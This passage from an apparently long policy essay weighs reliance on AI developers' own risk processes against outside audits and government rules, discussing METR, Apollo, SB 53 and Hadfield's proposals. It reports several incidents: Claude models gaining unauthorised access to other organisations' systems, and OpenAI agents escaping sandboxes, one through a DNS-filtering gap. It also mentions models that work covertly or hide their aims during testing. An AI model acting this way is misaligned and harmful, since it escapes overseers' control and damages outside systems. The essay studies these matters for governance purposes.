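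In both the October and November reviews, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public text. Two reviews of one company do not establish a pattern, and a company determined to hide the differences would not have let METR describe them. Redaction does not always matter this much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators stated that they had left out no redacted information important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

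Outside scrutiny can also help before the assessor has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which a duty to publish a framework would not have revealed.

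### Who chooses the assessors

Developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, but the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

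METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it does not seem short of money. It has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. A regulator that wants expert advice may therefore have to get it from people who also depend on developers for access.

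Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and the two organisations are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

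Gyges was writing in September, before METR published either autumn review. In those reviews, METR contradicted Anthropic on points that mattered to the company, which is some evidence against the charge that the two are too close. The reviews don't answer the objection about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

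OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

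Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could work covertly against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This is a real protection, although readers still won't know what was left out.

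Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. It may be useful, but buying help with safety research is not the same as submitting to an audit.

### What counts as an audit

Each of these engagements has its own terms, such as Anthropic's veto over METR's October review and OpenAI's rules for Apollo. The European code's advice on testing time and model access is the closest thing to a common standard, but it does not specify how much evidence an auditor needs before vouching for a company's controls. Because there is so little agreement on what an audit involves, a thorough investigation and a brief review of paperwork could both satisfy the Joint Commitment.

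Some of the organisations that discuss such standards also stand to gain from them. EY, which summarised the mandatory audits proposed in Congress, is one of the world's largest audit firms and an obvious potential bidder for the work. Accenture earns much of its income from helping clients adopt new technology, including AI. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, as EconoTimes reports, and her company is in talks to become an evaluator. She is probably right, since a second assessor could rerun a repeatable test instead of relying on the first assessor's result. But audit firms have a stronger interest in rules that require many audits than in rules that make it easy to fail a client.

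### Whether procedure has offset unequal information

Teubner's second condition was that procedure should let the weaker side contest the stronger side's decisions. METR's work at Anthropic has come close to meeting it. METR's staff learned things that Anthropic had not published, disagreed with the company in public and told readers where evidence was missing. A voluntary arrangement allowed all this, which is more than a sceptic about self-regulation would have predicted.

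The public and most officials have gained much less, because they can read METR's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. Anthropic could also choose to end METR's access. The company redacts information because competitors could use it, but that does not justify withholding it from a regulator who must keep it secret. The Commission could use its power to demand documents containing this kind of evidence, while California's emergency office depends on summaries that the developers write.

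## Arguments for and against relying on developers' risk processes

Developers might write better safety rules than regulators would, because they know more about their systems and can learn faster. But competition may push developers to weaken those rules, regulators see mostly what developers choose to show them, and the public is poorly placed to object.

### Knowledge and speed

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) thinks it is almost impossible for a government to specify in any detail what frontier AI developers should do, because developers keep their methods secret, no established science predicts what a larger model will be able to do, and universities cannot afford to build one to find out. A car regulator, by contrast, can buy a car, crash it and take it apart, and can use published science to help predict how a new design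 would behave.

Fixed rules also become outdated quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better when given more time to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. SB 53 uses the same threshold.

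But rapid progress also outpaces outside checks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track the "time horizon" of AI models for METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, the horizon grows by about three-quarters between the quarterly summaries that California receives.

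The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend matters more here because it determines how quickly an assessment becomes outdated.

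Assessors are short of people as well as time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to measure a model late or skip it. AI cannot yet do much of this work for them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

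The speed of AI development is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but it does little to justify light supervision. If anything, it is a reason to make developers pass checks before going ahead, because they then have to wait for the assessor.

### Learning from evidence

Procedural rules can also produce evidence for better rules later, which is part of California's reasoning. Ball and Ramakrishnan say gathering such evidence is arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now. They add that if a law applied only once a model showed dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. A duty to test and report, whatever the results, avoids that problem.

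An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how such learning can work. An AI agent searching for information inside a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The escape did little damage, and OpenAI responded by blocking the route at two independent layers and abandoning the training run.

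Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the main goal should be to prevent existentially dangerous AI until developers know with high confidence how to build it safely. He expects that to take many years of slower development. If he is right, a regulator cannot wait for an accident to show which safeguards fail, because nobody could undo the harm.

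The learning argument works only if small failures come before large ones and somebody acts on them. That seems reasonable for cyberattacks, which happen often and vary in severity. It is much less plausible for a model that hides its aims until it can no longer be stopped, since such a model would behave as well in testing as a safe one. Procedural regulation should therefore handle some of the risks in a safety framework better than others.

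### Competition and self-restraint

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. A company that holds back a model bears the cost, while its competitors may gain customers. Some developers have already weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation. SB 53 fines developers for breaking their commitments, which gives them a reason to commit to less. A regulator could remove that reason by judging whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company followed it.

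Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes an opposing force in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". The evidence is his account of his own company, though firms short of talented staff would plausibly listen to such recruits.

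The companies have also slowed down to their own disadvantage. OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. After the DNS escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, although its public products kept running. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the changes that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

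Anthropic took precautions without an incident prompting it to. In November it announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

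Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Both views could be right, because Anthropic gave up time on one large training run but continued its other research.

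The estimate excludes any security or alignment gains for Anthropic, which were the stated purpose of the delay. The 14-day wait might slow progress more. Lifland predicts that keeping it in force throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

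These episodes are evidence against the claim that competition always overrides caution, but weaker evidence that a company's written rules restrain it. OpenAI stopped after something went wrong, and Anthropic "recently decided" to require a higher standard than before, a change it could later reverse. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but agreement could be difficult, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development rather than rely on goodwill. He also wants it to leave states free to go further in most areas.

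### Who bargains for the public

In collective bargaining, Teubner's best example, workers had unions to represent them, but people exposed to AI risk have no equivalent. Hadfield calls the result a "democratic deficit," in which companies and industry-led bodies decide how much risk is acceptable, with little input from government.

Employees come closest to having bargaining power, because they know what happens inside the company and their employers compete to keep them. Siddiqui links OpenAI's more cautious approach in September partly to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers. Whistleblower protection makes such warnings safer to give. But although employees can report a danger or leave, the public did not choose them to negotiate on its behalf, and those who depend on the company for a living may not want to.

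Outside evaluators can speak more freely, and METR describes its purpose as informing the public. But METR also depends on developers for access. It can publish its objections and stop working with a developer, but a union with only those powers would win few concessions.

A consumer body like Germany's Stiftung Warentest would avoid that dependence by testing models that anyone can buy. METR's time-horizon measurements of public models already work somewhat like this. But such a body could not buy the unreleased models that companies use internally.

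Legislatures could compel disclosure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's redacted assessment. Hadfield proposes a national register that would make disclosure routine. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run and what dangers they knew of. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so officials could halt its use by suspending the registration.

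The register would give officials both information and leverage, which evaluators and whistleblowers lack. Under Hadfield's proposal, developers must register a model if they want to deploy it in the country, so a model kept for internal research could stay off the register.

### A precedent from pollution control

From around 1990, fourteen American states required factories that used toxic chemicals to study their processes and draw up their own plans to pollute less. Massachusetts, for one, did not require factories to carry out their plans.

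In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear tested whether these laws worked. She used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in states with planning laws against changes elsewhere. The laws were associated with toxic releases about 30% lower than she would otherwise have expected, but the effect faded after about six years.

This is encouraging for reflexive law, because firms changed what they did even though the state prescribed no result. But AI differs in two ways. Wasted chemicals cost a factory money, so a plan could pay for itself, whereas a safeguard may delay a product or make it less useful. Plants also reported their releases in pounds every year, so Bennear could check whether the laws had worked, but AI developers cannot report how much catastrophic risk they produced in a year.

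### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with general principles, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely supervise how developers comply with them. As knowledge improves, regulation would rely more on specific rules, such as one prescribing the test for a dangerous capability. Governments would urgently build up their expertise in the meantime.

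The plan rests on seven stated assumptions, including that risks are changing fast, that developers are best placed to devise new safeguards, and that regulators have limited expertise and access. It also assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. That seems fair, but close supervision still takes expertise, and a government that adopted the principles before it had expert staff would rely on developers' interpretation of them.

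Lawmakers could already write certain requirements as rules, as Schuett and colleagues accept, and internal audit looks like a good candidate. Most of the companies that SaferAI scored had nothing about internal audit in their frameworks, though auditors in other industries know how to do it.

### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers, whichever models they build. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This threshold would be easier to keep up to date than a computing threshold, and it would exempt smaller firms.

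Regulating developers rather than models would also cover risks that do not come from any single model. For example, a company might fail to protect a secret training method, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that can provide information about pathogens. SB 53 partly takes this approach because it uses a computing threshold to identify developers but then regulates how they govern themselves.

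A developer might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious. They have no good answer to the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to cheaper models from companies below the threshold. They also don't say how strict the duties should be, and their examples range from disclosure to the operating licences and continuous inspections of nuclear power.

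### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market in regulation. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model should make it no easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators to work out the tests and safeguards needed to achieve that outcome. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and meet its requirements.

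Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes the government requires would lose its licence and all its customers. Competing regulators would also have a reason to report one another's failures. She argues that private regulators would probably be no easier to capture than public ones and might be harder, but she does not claim that these incentives would end regulatory capture.

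Hadfield's proposal lets the government decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision SB 53 leaves to companies. But it works only if officials can tell whether a private regulator is achieving the required outcome. They can count accidents involving self-driving cars, but for a biological attack that has never happened, they would have to rely on tests, and Hadfield herself says the science of testing AI for such risks is not yet established. Without reliable tests, a lenient private regulator could keep its licence for years.

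### Limits set by government

Governments could also set limits themselves and require approval before a developer goes ahead. Amodei would let the government block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the model posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, although he expects bitter disputes because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still prefers a flawed government decision to trusting companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

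Simpler limits would leave less to argue about. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. He would prefer a longer wait, and thinks a cap on the computing power companies devote to AI research is more promising.

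Both are substantive rules, and they show that complexity is not always a reason to leave the outcome to developers. An inspector could check a date or an amount of computing power without understanding how the model works. But the waiting period would need a definition of "significantly greater capabilities", and if developers ran the tests, they would have a reason to find that their models did not meet it.
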